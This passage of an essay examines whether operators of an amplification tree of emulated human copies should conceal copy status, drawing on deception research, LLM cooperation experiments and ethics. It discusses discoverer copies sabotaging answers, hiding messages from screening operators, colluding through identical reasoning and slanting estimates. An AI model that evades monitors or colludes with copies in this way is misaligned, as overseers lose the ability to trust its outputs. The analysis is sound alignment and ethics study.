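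When both players were instructed to pursue the common good, a model told it was playing itself gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round. When both were instructed to be selfish, it gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more. The researchers then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and no longer asked the models to explain each move. Nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction. Two of the four models now gave less when told they were playing themselves, even when both players had selfish instructions.

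The repetition itself may have affected the first results. Claude Sonnet 4 commented on the reminders in a small number of rounds, and in one game it counted them up to the seventh. Long and Teplica think the reminders could have made the models sceptical. Operators who kept reminding Hugh that he was a copy might have the same problem.

The game measures generosity, whereas a copy doing a sample-size calculation needs to be accurate. The researchers also told the models who their opponent was, not that they were copies themselves. These were 2025 models, and Hugh might treat a copy who shares his childhood memories quite differently. Still, the results make it hard to assume that copies will cooperate better because they know about one another, and the exact wording may matter as much as what the copies are told.

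### An experiment with volunteers

Researchers could separate some of these effects by building a tree of human volunteers and telling them different things about their role. The design suggested below includes several precautions based on the flaws Ought listed in its own trial.

One statistician would write about 200 planning problems like the drug trial, each with a known best answer. Another would divide every problem into 13 questions, with one at the top, three below it and nine below those. This avoids a weakness in Ought's trial, where the same person chose the claim and built its tree. Volunteers would get 15 minutes for each question, and nobody would work twice on the same problem. Everyone working on a given copy of a tree would read the same account, as in HCH. There would be four accounts, each adding something to the one before:

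| Account | What the volunteer reads |
|---|---|
| Question only | The question, and any answers from the level below |
| Procedure | Also how the tree works and who will read the answer |
| Purpose | Also the client's decision and the questions higher up |
| Stand-in | Also that the volunteer is standing in for a named adviser, who will sign the final advice, and will never hear what comes of it |

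The stand-in account most closely matches the worry that a copy's work would not feel like his own. The researchers could make it true by finding a real adviser willing to sign. Comparing these volunteers with the purpose group would show whether people work less well in someone else's name. Comparing the purpose and procedure groups would show whether knowing what the work is for helps. To keep the amount of reading equal, the shorter accounts would include neutral material about the website.

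Suppose volunteers who know the procedure get 70 percent of questions right, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 75 percent. If each volunteer answers 12 questions, and answers from the same person are mildly correlated, the researchers would need about 220 people in each of four groups, or 880 in all. At three hours each and $15 an hour, the volunteers' time would cost about $40,000. These volunteers would fill roughly 200 trees in each group. Comparing the final answers at the top of the trees would be less sensitive, since 200 trees per group could reliably reveal only a difference of about 13 percentage points.

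An assistant would first remove phrases that revealed which account the volunteer had read, so that scorers could mark the answers without knowing. Scorers would mark the result and, separately, whether the answer stated its assumptions and would be useful to the next reader. The researchers would also record how long people worked, how often they admitted they could not answer, and how many quit. They would fix the scoring rules in advance and report the quitters in every comparison, since an account that drives away careless people could otherwise seem to improve accuracy. At the end, each volunteer could put a value on an extra year of a patient's life, to show whether the account had changed judgments as well as effort.

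A smaller version could test how people answer when they are their own colleagues. About 50 volunteers would each fill every place in several trees over six weeks, with the questions mixed up so that they were unlikely to remember them. For half the questions, the software would truthfully say that the question came from the volunteer's own earlier session and that the answer would go back to a later one. The rest would arrive without a sender. If people wrote shorter and more useful answers when they knew they were writing to themselves, that would support one of the main practical arguments for telling copies that they are copies.

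If the stand-in group did clearly worse than the purpose group, operators would have some reason to expect that copies who know they are copies would also do worse. If it did just as well, a defender of concealment could still argue that Hugh would work badly because he has lost his home and his future, whereas volunteers return to theirs after the session.

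## What concealment does to trust and honesty

A copy who catches the operators misleading him learns that they are willing to deceive him, and much of what he believes about his situation comes from them.

### From one false statement to the rest

Suppose the operators told Hugh that a foundation wants his advice, that his machine is an ordinary prediction program, and that he can go home at six. If he then works out that he is a copy, he has reason to wonder whether there is a foundation, whether anyone will use his answer, and what will happen to him at six.

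Catching one lie could make him doubt everything else the operators tell him. Suppose he began the day 95 percent sure that they never lie to him, and thought that if they do lie, half of what they tell him is false. He would then have given any one of their statements a 2.5 percent chance of being false. Once he catches a lie, he knows that they do lie, and the chance for each of their other statements rises to 50 percent.

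The copy doesn't have to doubt everything equally, because he can ask what the operators would gain from each lie. If they hid that he was a copy to keep him calm, they might well lie about what happens at the end of the day for the same reason. They would gain nothing by misstating the relapse rates, and those figures came from another copy of Hugh anyway. But if the operators screen messages between copies for hints that they are copies, he can't be sure that the question reached him as the other copy wrote it.

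Operators would also find it hard to regain his trust. They could sincerely promise to store him tonight instead of deleting him, but he could not check the promise, and he would have just caught them deceiving him.

Not telling a copy that he is one might damage trust nearly as much as lying to him. In *The Costs of Deception*, a review of psychological experiments, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) note that researchers generally do not count leaving something out as deception. But they add that people fill gaps with natural assumptions, and may become suspicious when one proves false. For example, people assume that an experiment has not started when they walk into the laboratory. Hugh's belief that he is the man he remembers being is among the most natural assumptions a person can make.

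Ortmann and Hertwig describe an experiment as a game in which the researcher chooses whether to be honest and the participant chooses whether to trust. People often trust a stranger once, but many stop after a betrayal. In one study they cite, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although everyone had a new partner in each round, half of those who were betrayed stopped cooperating.

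Each copy plays this game with the operators for only one day, so the operators might think they have no reputation to protect. But the original deals with them for as long as the project lasts. If he learns that they deceived yesterday's copies, every copy they make from then on will remember it. Economists forbid deception in their experiments partly because one deceptive laboratory could make a shared pool of volunteers distrust other laboratories too, and HCH has only one man to draw on.

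Distrust can also make people dismiss things that are true. Ortmann and Hertwig describe a participant who had an epileptic seizure during a psychology experiment. Three of the five other participants later said they had thought the experimenter staged it. A copy who knew that the operators had staged his morning might similarly ignore a real warning about the drug's side effects.

### What a discoverer could do

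Suppose the man with the 200-patient question works out at noon that he is a copy and that the operators hid this from him. He might well still finish the calculation and report that the trial needs nearly 600 people, because the patients need a sound trial no matter who calculates its size.

He could also answer carelessly and guess that 200 is enough. If the foundation funded the trial on that basis and the drug worked as well as hoped, the trial would still have just over a 60 percent chance of missing the benefit. A deliberately false answer would do the same damage. *Deception and reciprocity*, a laboratory study, found that people lied more often to those who had treated them unkindly, and found no evidence of moral reluctance when the lie cost the liar money. But a copy who lied would hurt the patients and mislead another deceived copy, while the operators might never notice.

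If he withheld the answer, he could write "I could not do this", and the copy above would not know whether he had refused or failed. That copy might use another of his ten queries on the same question, and the next copy might find the same clue and refuse too.

A copy could also give the right answer and add a message to the other copies. Operators who screened for hints could miss one that only Hugh would understand, such as a line from a letter he never sent. The copy who received it would learn that he was a copy while in the middle of his work, with no preparation, and would have to decide whether to pass the message on.

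Finally, he could bargain, for instance by refusing to give the figure until the operators promised to store him. A single copy has little to bargain with, because the operators can give the question to another copy, which takes one more day of computing. He would be in a stronger position if the replacements refused too. If each refused independently one time in ten, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that the next two both did. If they all noticed the same clue and reasoned the same way, the next two would almost certainly both refuse. The operators could remove the clue before trying again, but only if they knew what it was. Even if they promised to store him, the copy would have no reason to believe them.

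Experiments on language models give a little evidence about whether similar minds would act together without communicating. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, then had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always betrayed at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent but never at 100. Cooperation was harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. When Long and Teplica told models that they were playing themselves, the effect depended heavily on the wording. The models' written reasoning in the similarity experiment suggests that they cooperated largely because they expected a higher score, so copies who acted together would not necessarily be acting for the original.

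The discoverer's options involve different kinds of honesty. He is accurate if he does not mislead the questioner about the trial, candid if he admits his doubts about the question or his situation, and loyal if he works for the original's aims instead of his own.

| What the discoverer does | Accurate | Candid | Loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as asked and says nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers carelessly | Probably not | No | No |
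| Pretends that he could not do it | No | No | No |
| Answers and warns other copies | Yes | Yes | Only if the original would want them to know |
| Demands something in return | Only if he gets it | Yes | No |

The foundation would be happy if the copy answered as asked and didn't mention that he knew the secret, but then the operators wouldn't know it was out. Students in experiments often keep quiet like this. Ortmann and Hertwig cite a study in which an accomplice secretly told participants about the experiment beforehand. When the researchers later asked whether they had known anything, between about 30 and 80 percent, depending on the conditions, falsely said no. In another study, participants worked out the deception by talking while the experimenter was out of the room, and didn't mention it when he later questioned them. A copy who feared what the operators might do to him would have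 a much stronger reason to hide what he knew.

### How people behave after a deception

Economists worry that people who have been through a deceptive experiment may not believe researchers in later ones, and may then make capricious and unreliable decisions (*What is considered deception in experimental economics?*).

In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested this on 261 people, mostly students, at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants played a game in which one player could send some of $20 to a partner, the researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. For 129 participants, the partner was secretly a computer program, which the researchers revealed at the end. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited all the participants to what looked like an unrelated experiment.

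| In the later experiment | Deceived earlier | Not deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Came back | 51% | 58% |
| Women who came back | 43% | 66% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| Average amount kept when dividing $20 with a stranger | $14.92 | $14.58 |
| Betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 65% |

The overall difference in return rates was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in generosity and betrayal. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent gamblers had stopped taking the experiment seriously, and a tree would need to avoid such carelessness. But the result rests on nine people in one group and two in the other. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, both this result and the lower return rate remained significant only among women.

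Distrust may also have spread from one statement to another in their study. The researchers had picked one round at random to decide each person's pay, and the last round usually paid badly. Among people who got the last round, 40 percent of those who had been deceived came back, compared with 62 percent of those who had not. Among everyone else, deception made almost no difference. Jamison and colleagues think the unlucky players may have wrongly suspected the researchers of cheating them over the pay too. This comparison did not survive the strict correction either, but it suggests that people who have caught one lie may suspect another when something else goes badly. A copy who expects the operators to delete him has far more reason to suspect further lies than a student who received a small payment.

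Later studies have mostly found that deception has little effect on behaviour. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a 2019 study of more than 600 people by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch. Participants who had been deceived before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious participants played money-dividing games much like everyone else. The statistical analysis favoured no effect of suspicion over some effect by more than 30 to 1.

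Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, report that a repeat of the Berkeley experiment, in which only 8 percent of participants dropped out between the two parts, found no differences in behaviour. They also ran two experiments of their own, with 927 and 1,209 online workers, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting lucky coin flips or die rolls that nobody could check. They told some workers the true purpose of the study and others a false one. In the second experiment, they made one group suspicious, as intended, by saying the study was about "Juggling Clowns". People cheated a little in every group, and the false purposes made no reliable difference to how much.

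These results are reassuring about mild deceptions, but the lie to a copy is a different kind of deception. Rahwan and colleagues found that workers minded false statements about a study's purpose less than almost any other deception. They were among those most concerned about false feedback about themselves, which is closer to what a copy receives. Among workers who had never experienced deception in a study, 31 percent said they had lost, or would lose, trust in researchers because of it.

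A copy who discovered the lie would also do so while still working, whereas the Berkeley students learned of theirs after they had finished. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants within the same experiment. The suspicious participants conformed less in ten of them, and there was no significant difference in the other four. In other experiments, researchers or their accomplices told participants about the deception in advance. Detailed tip-offs and definite statements that deception would occur tended to change behavior, while a vague warning that it might usually did not.

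A copy who has worked out that he is a copy resembles the people with definite knowledge, so the studies that found no effect may understate how much he would change. The vague warning is more like telling someone that he may be the original or a copy. That gives some support to this kind of truthful message, although the warning may have changed little because the participants already expected psychologists to deceive them.

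All the comparisons between suspicious and trusting people depend on researchers telling them apart. Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, in the APS Observer, point out that nobody has verified the questions researchers use to do this. If many suspicious people hide their suspicion, researchers will count them as trusting and could miss a real difference between the groups.

### When the suffering might not be real

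In Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, a scientist told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study in which Milgram's assistant examined how far the volunteers had believed the story. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain chose weaker shocks on average than those who did not.

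Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, describes a reanalysis of 656 questionnaires. About 56 percent of the volunteers had refused to continue at some point, and those who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times as likely to refuse.

Niemi, Machery and Doris disagree in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They write that obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would have been so distressed if they knew the shocks were fake. Both sides rely on what the volunteers said afterwards, when those who had continued to the strongest shock had a good reason to say they had never believed the shocks were real.

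If Perry and colleagues are right, a copy who discovers the deception might do harm without resentment. Once he has seen that his office and his journey to work were not what they seemed, he could easily conclude that the operators invented the patients too, and that a wrong figure would hurt nobody. If the operators had told him the truth about himself, he would have more reason to believe them when they said the patients were real.

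### Would an informed copy be more honest?

A copy who has known since the morning that he is a copy has no reason to hide that knowledge, so he can be more candid. If he thinks a question is badly framed, or finds that fear of deletion is affecting his work, he can write that down. He is also probably about as accurate as a deceived copy who suspects nothing, at least on a sample-size calculation. His loyalty is less certain, because he knows that his interests now differ from the original's.

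In 2012, a reader raised this worry about Christiano's earlier plan, suggesting that selfish simulated people might make the AI system serve them. If Hugh, the original, wishes "that I may live in comfort", a copy with exactly the same wish wants comfort for himself rather than for Hugh, because "I" now refers to the copy. Even a perfect copy of Hugh's values could therefore work against him.

Another commenter worried that a system that gave everyone equal weight might neglect real people, because simulated people would outnumber them. An unselfish copy of Hugh could likewise conclude that the interests of 1,111,111,110 copies matter more than those of one original.

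In the 2012 plan, these people would have had enormous power because they were to write the goal. The man with the 200-patient question only writes a short answer about a drug trial, and other copies decide what to do with it. No figure he could give would get him stored or make the operators treat copies better, so the objection barely applies to him, however selfish he is.

It applies much more strongly when the question is about copies. Suppose the operators ask the tree whether they can afford to store every copy, and the estimated cost is ten numbers multiplied together, each from a different copy. The copies are all the same man with the same temptation, so they could all shade their numbers down without conspiring. If each does so by 5 percent, the estimate comes out about 40 percent too low.

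Each copy could do this only if he knew what his number was for, and he would learn that from the list of earlier questions. For such questions, the operators could tell the copies that they were withholding the purpose, or promise to store the copies whatever they answered. They could also ask the original, although he might prefer a high estimate if he had to pay the bill.

A deceived copy has no such temptation while the deception lasts, because he thinks the original's interests are his own. Concealment may therefore produce more loyal answers until a copy discovers the truth, and less loyal ones afterwards. Suppose that deceived copies who suspect nothing never slant an answer to suit themselves, that informed copies do so with probability *s*, and that discoverers do so with the higher probability *d*. If a fraction *q* of the deceived copies find out, concealment leads to fewer slanted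 answers only when

*q* × *d* < *s*, or equivalently *q* < *s*/*d*.

Say that copies who are told they are copies slant one answer in 1,000, and copies who find out on their own slant one in 20. Concealment then leads to fewer slanted answers only if fewer than 2 percent of copies find out. If copies who find out are only twice as likely to slant an answer as copies who are told, concealment leads to fewer slanted answers as long as fewer than half find out.

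The studies by Krasnow and colleagues and by Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the gap between *s* and *d* could be small, which favours concealment. The experiments in which people knew for certain that researchers were deceiving them suggest that it could be larger. But the participants in all these studies had little at stake and could go home afterwards, so the results can't show what a man would do if he found out that the people who lied to him also controlled whether he would exist tomorrow.

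## Is it wrong to deceive an emulated person?

Even if concealment gave the foundation better advice, the operators might still wrong the copies by concealing the truth from them. This depends first on whether the copies can be wronged at all.

### Whether anyone is there

Suppose surgeons replace one of Hugh's neurons with an electronic device that receives and sends exactly the same signals. He behaves as before and notices nothing, because noticing would eventually change what he says or does. The surgeons replace the rest of his neurons in the same way, then take the devices out of his head and feed them the same signals directly. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* uses this thought experiment to support the view that a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious, since Hugh would never notice his experience fading.

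A sceptic can answer that Hugh's consciousness could fade even though he would never report it. The FAQ replies that whatever consciousness is, it must be what causes people to say that they are conscious. The brain's material plays no part in causing them to say so, so a computer that processes information in the same way has as much reason as Hugh to call itself conscious.

If a running copy does have Hugh's experiences, it is hard to see why the copy should matter less than Hugh. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) starts from the premise that any difference in the moral consideration we owe two beings must rest on some relevant difference between them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that if two beings work in the same way and have the same experiences, neither what they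 are made of nor how they came to exist gives one a higher moral status. It adds that beings of equal status may still need different treatment. Hugh has a home to return to and his copy does not, so their needs differ, but that does not justify lying to the copy.

An emulated person might not have any experiences. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks consciousness may depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation that left out this process could talk exactly like Hugh without feeling anything.

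Anders Sandberg wrote an early survey of the subject, *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that it is better to assume that emulated people have feelings and rights. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if there is even a 1 percent chance that an emulation has interests like a human's, its creators must justify what they do to it. They think a probability of 50 percent or more would be reasonable.

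For the full ten-level tree, a 1 percent chance gives an average of 11 million deceived people. This average is a little misleading because the copies all run on the same kind of machine, so probably either all of them have experiences or none do. The operators would have a 99 percent chance of deceiving nobody and a 1 percent chance of deceiving 1.1 billion people. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody would let an airline impose a risk of that size on its passengers.

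If a copy is only predicted, there may be nobody to deceive, but the prediction could still contain a conscious mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI system could create conscious beings within its own thinking and mistreat them. A predictor may need to model much more of Hugh to predict what he would say about the value of a year of life than to predict his arithmetic. If so, a prediction is most likely to contain a mind on the questions where the fidelity argument for concealment is strongest.

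### What the lie takes from him

Bradley and Saad build their case around an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company trains to be safe and useful. The company regularly tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, to see what she does. It finds that she is best at paperwork when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. It also lets her hand parts of a problem to copies who exist just long enough to solve them. Deception is one of ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad find in her treatment, along with destruction, confinement and exploitation. They say even people who accept some lies should object to deceiving someone on this scale when it is not mainly for her benefit.

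Bostrom and Shulman similarly list deception and the lack of informed consent among the features of present AI training that would be extremely unethical if applied to humans.

Hugh's copy endures less than Emma does. He spends one ordinary day at a desk, nobody rewrites his values, and he may hear at most one lie. So anyone who objects to deceiving him has to explain what is wrong with that one day.

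One explanation, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that a liar uses another person for a purpose that the person has had no chance to accept or refuse. The copy thinks he is earning a fee by advising a client, but he is supplying one line of a calculation for someone else to use. A defender can reply that Hugh would share the real purpose, since he wants the patients to have a sound trial, and that employees often don't know what their work is for. But an employee knows that his firm has plans it hasn't told him about, so he can ask about them or resign. The copy has no reason to do either, because he thinks he already knows what his work is for. If the true client were a rival drug company looking for an excuse to stop the trial, he would do the same calculation and never find out.

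Chomanski adopts a definition of vulnerability that fits a copy well. A person is extremely vulnerable to someone when he lacks something he needs in order to flourish, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to withhold it. A copy depends on his operators in this way for the truth about his own situation. This objection applies both to operators who hide copy status and to those who disclose it but hide the purpose of the question.

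A more serious complaint is that lying to the copy takes away his choice of how to spend the only hours he has. If Hugh is 45 and expects to live another 40 years, a day spent on sample sizes is about one 14,600th of his remaining time, and he gives it up without much thought. For a copy whom the operators will delete tonight, the same day is all the time he has left. If he knew this, he might still choose to work on sample sizes, but he might instead want to write to his wife, even knowing that nobody would deliver the letter, or listen to music, or sit and think.

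The operators could answer that the copy has few choices in a closed room, would probably waste the day on dread if he knew, and would not exist without the work. People in a hospice also have few choices, but nobody thinks this entitles the staff to decide how they spend their last day. Giving a child life does not entitle parents to his labour either. The original's generous fee does not compensate the copy. Bradley and Saad observe that a gift to a stranger does not make up for a theft from you, and after the copying, the original and the copy are two people with separate lives.

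It is less clear that the lie harms a copy who never discovers it. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions, persuades many people that a life can go badly even if it feels fine. Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter will disagree and say that the copy had a good day. Much of what seems sad about the copy's position also comes from the deletion, which would happen even if he were told the truth.

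Still, the lie itself does some harm. Suppose the deceived copy spends his lunch break planning his daughter's birthday party on Saturday. A copy who knew his situation would have used that half hour differently, perhaps on something he cared about more. The complaint about his hours already covers this harm without needing a theory of what makes a life go well, so it is the harder objection to answer.

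### What the original can agree to

The obvious defence is that Hugh agreed. Bradley and Saad reject this defence for Emma, partly because the company has to shape her mind before she can consent to anything, including the shaping. This objection doesn't apply to Hugh, who is an adult with his own values before anyone copies him and can study the plan for as long as he likes.

There is also a good argument that the original's agreement carries over to the copy. A minute after the copying, the copy remembers signing as clearly as the original does and has the same reasons for having signed. If that memory and those reasons bind the original, they seem to bind the copy too.

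The original signed for himself and his copies, but he keeps the fee and goes home while the copies bear the burden. If he thinks of the copies as other people, he has a conflict of interest, like a guardian who hires out his ward. If he follows Elga and considers himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, he should be almost certain that he will find himself a copy the next morning, and agreement given with that expectation would count for much more. The operators could ask him which view he held when he signed.

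In the Live Science interview, Sandberg leaves open whether a contract applies to both the original and the copy when one of the parties is copied. Cold Takes sketches an optimistic future for digital people with a firm rule that copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing.

Even if the copy is bound by the agreement he remembers making, the operators are not entitled to force him to keep it. A singer who refuses to perform after promising to may owe the theatre an apology and some money, but nobody may lock her in until she sings. A patient who has agreed to an operation can change her mind on the way to surgery. Doctors normally follow a patient's advance instructions only when she can no longer decide for herself, and the copy still can. His memory of agreeing gives him a reason to do the work, but nobody else may use it to justify ignoring his refusal.

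So a copy must be able to withdraw and have a life to go to afterwards. If the operators delete any copy who stops working, he can only choose between working for the day and being deleted sooner. In the future that Cold Takes describes, every digital person starts with a paid contract for the computing he needs, which lasts until at least 100 years after the birth of the person he was copied from. He can also ask to be switched off. A similar guarantee would give a copy a real choice about whether to work.

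People often consent to being deceived, as when they play poker or go to a magic show, but it is hard for Hugh to give informed consent to this particular lie. If he agrees to the lie itself, his copies will remember agreeing and will not believe it. If he agrees only to unspecified "misleading information", as a volunteer in an experiment can, he has not been told the one fact most likely to change his mind.

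The operators could try to get around this by scanning Hugh on Monday, then explaining everything to him and getting his signature on Tuesday. They would then run copies from Monday's scan. Each copy would know nothing about the plan, but a man almost identical to him would have approved all of it.

The approval Hugh signed on Tuesday is excellent evidence of what his copy would have said if asked, but it is not the copy's consent. Surgeons act on a guess about what an unconscious patient would want because they can't ask her. The operators could ask the copy at any time, but they don't because the question would reveal that he is a copy. Hugh also knew when he signed that he was not one of the copies he was signing for.

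Someone other than Hugh could consent for the copy. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that an ethics committee consent on behalf of a "mindclone" that does not yet exist, much as a medical review committee does for people who cannot consent. A committee would have no fee to gain and could bargain for better terms than Hugh would. But the proposal concerns consent to coming into existence, and it includes a duty not to harm the newcomer intentionally. Unlike a newborn, a copy of Hugh can speak for himself from his first minute, so the committee's authority would end almost immediately.

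Bostrom and Shulman accept that if an AI system can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent, but they do not think consent is always enough. They worry that copying one unusually compliant person could create a vast exploited underclass. A full tree copies one willing man more than a billion times, so a mistake about whether his willingness is healthy would affect every copy.

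Truthful uncertainty fits much better with advance consent, because the plan doesn't require Hugh to forget anything. Bradley and Saad do mention that the company might deceive Emma by keeping her slightly unsure whether she is still in training, but she never agreed to this, and the company does it to control her. Hugh is more like a patient in a trial who may be on a placebo. But that patient can leave the trial whichever pill she got, so the comparison holds only if the operators let the copies withdraw too.

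### The rules psychologists follow

Psychologists deceive people fairly often and have written rules about it. Texas State University's *From Moral Principles to Ethics Codes* reproduces these rules from the code of the American Psychological Association (APA). Its broad definition of deception includes not telling participants the full design or true purpose of a study, even if nobody says anything false. By this standard, operators who stayed silent and let Hugh trust his memories would be deceiving him, although many economists would say they were not.

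Under the code, psychologists may deceive participants only when the study's scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants as early as they can, preferably when participants finish and no later than the end of data collection, and must let them withdraw their data.

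The requirement that no honest method be feasible rules out most concealment in a tree before the harder questions arise. For the 200-patient question, telling the copy would probably work at least as well. For questions about the value of a life, the operators could use truthful uncertainty or ask the original. To justify concealment, they would have to show that these alternatives fail, and nobody has tried them.

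It is less certain how much benefit would justify the lie. Advice on one drug trial hardly seems enough, since the foundation could hire a statistician. The builders of a tree that set the goals of a very powerful AI system would have a stronger case, because they could argue that everyone else's safety justifies deceiving some copies for a day. Bradley and Saad are wary of this kind of argument, though they do not say that it can never succeed. They warn that people have often excused atrocities by pointing to the benefits for their own group, and that if every developer reasons that a less scrupulous rival would do worse, they create the race they are afraid of.

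The rule about distress has the strange result that a more complete deception passes more easily, because a lie that works perfectly causes no distress. The code was written for people who go on living after the session, and it doesn't specifically address participants who are deleted when it ends. Even if we accept the rule, it is hard to satisfy in a full tree, where about 1,100 copies would discover the deception if each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

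Participants also get a debriefing, which explains the deception afterwards. A deleted copy never gets one, but this is the operators' choice, since half an hour at the end of his day would add about 2 percent to the time they have to run him. The main obstacle is that they would have to tell him that he is not who he thinks he is, that they misled him about it, and that he has a few minutes left. Telling him this would cause most of the harm that a debriefing is supposed to undo.

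The code does allow psychologists to delay or withhold the explanation when "scientific or humane values" justify it, as long as they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. An operator might use this exception to spare the copy distress. The 1982 wording, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, was stricter and gave the researcher a special responsibility to make sure that withholding the explanation had no damaging consequences for the participant. That requires checking on the participant afterward, which is impossible once a copy has been deleted. An exception meant for the occasional upsetting result would also become standard procedure for a billion people.

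The right to withdraw data is hard to honour in an amplification tree because other copies soon use each answer. By the evening, the copy above the man with the 200-patient question has already used that man's figure and sent an answer of his own further up. To honour a refusal, the operators would have to hold every answer until its writer had been told he was a copy, and run another copy for a day whenever one refused. If Hugh would be inclined to object, they might have to run a great many copies.

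The operators could find out beforehand whether he would mind being deceived. Psychologists sometimes describe a planned deception to people similar to the participants and ask whether they would have minded. The operators could get better evidence by deceiving 100 copies, telling them everything that evening, letting them go on living, and asking whether they approved. Because the copies are so alike, 100 similar answers would strongly suggest how other copies would answer. But those 100 would be answering as survivors, so their approval would not show that copies the operators meant to delete would approve. The test would also deceive 100 people to learn whether deceiving them was acceptable.

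### Sparing him the news

Doctors used to routinely withhold bad news from patients. When Donald Oken surveyed physicians at a Chicago hospital in 1961, 90 percent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a repeat of the survey published in 1979, 97 percent preferred to tell them. By then treatment had improved, and more people accepted that patients should make their own decisions. Courts in England and the United States still recognise a narrow exception to the duty to disclose, for information that would seriously harm the patient.

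The best case for a merciful lie is narrower still. A woman is dying in hospital after a car crash that killed her son, and she asks the doctor whether the boy is all right. She has perhaps an hour to live. None of her decisions depend on the answer, she will not live long enough for her grief to ease, and the doctor gains nothing by lying. Many people who dislike lying would forgive the doctor for saying that the boy is fine.

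If a copy has only one day to live, learning that he is a copy would spoil it, and he could do nothing to change his situation. Telling him would be meant to let him choose how to use the day, but if he would spend it in terror, the news might leave him with fewer choices. This seems to be the strongest argument for hiding the truth for the copy's own sake, and it gets stronger the less time he has and the worse he would take the news.

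The operators differ from the doctor in two ways. First, they want something from the copy, and he works better for them if he stays calm, so they cannot easily tell whether they are deceiving him out of mercy or for their own convenience. Second, they caused his predicament by choosing to create a man who has one day to live and would be terrified to find out. Bradley and Saad reject a similar excuse from Emma's makers, who say that they destroy her in self-defence, because the makers created the danger themselves. Mercy might justify an operator who inherits a running copy that cannot be saved and decides not to volunteer the truth, but it does much less to justify a plan to make a billion such copies and comfort them all.

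Medical ethics also recognises a right not to know. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, has a 50 percent chance of developing it. A test can give the answer years before any symptoms, but many people at risk prefer not to take it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects the wish not to know.

A woman who declines a genetic test knows that she may carry the gene, so her choice doesn't support hiding from Hugh that he may be a copy, even if he would sincerely prefer not to know whether he is one. She has heard the odds and can change her mind tomorrow, and nobody has falsely told her that her parent was healthy. Hugh would be in a similar position if he knew that he might be a copy and had asked the operators not to tell him unless he asked again. The operators would then be respecting his wishes without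 deceiving him, and he could still find out whenever he wanted.

If half the copies opened the envelope, the copies would no longer share the state of mind that made the policy attractive for questions of value. The operators could ask Hugh to leave the envelope sealed until he has written his answer. Most people would probably agree to that if the wait were a few hours and they knew that nothing terrible would happen to them afterwards.

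### Saving the copies for later

Much of the case against deceiving a copy depends on the fact that the copy is later deleted. In an online discussion of QACI, Leake's plan in which a user may go through the same week many times, a reader asked what would happen to the simulated users once the AI system had finished with them, and suggested saving them on disk so they could later live in the good future the plan was meant to bring about. Leake agreed, but added that a user with Leake's own attitude would probably accept those deaths anyway for a better chance of saving the world. Leake also pointed out that the copies don't need to be stored, because the process is deterministic and a computer could recompute them later.

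Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems. They want developers to store each system's full state when it stops running, or at least enough information to reconstruct it, and they suggest that about 0.1 percent of the cost of running the system might be a reasonable budget for this.

If the copies have experiences, saving a copy's state is much better than recomputing it. Suppose the operators keep only Monday's scan and a record of everything a copy read. To recover the copy as he was that evening, they must rerun his whole day, including the lie. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, recovering a deceived copy by this method, which needs less storage, means deceiving him a second time.

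Reviving the copies would take far more resources than storing them. The full tree does about three million years of work. Giving each copy another 40 years would take about 44 billion years of running time in total, 14,600 times as much as answering the foundation's question. An operator who promised this to everyone in the tree might not be able to keep the promise, and Bradley and Saad ask what would prevent someone from eventually destroying the backups. The promise would be easier to believe if the tree were small or reused stored answers.

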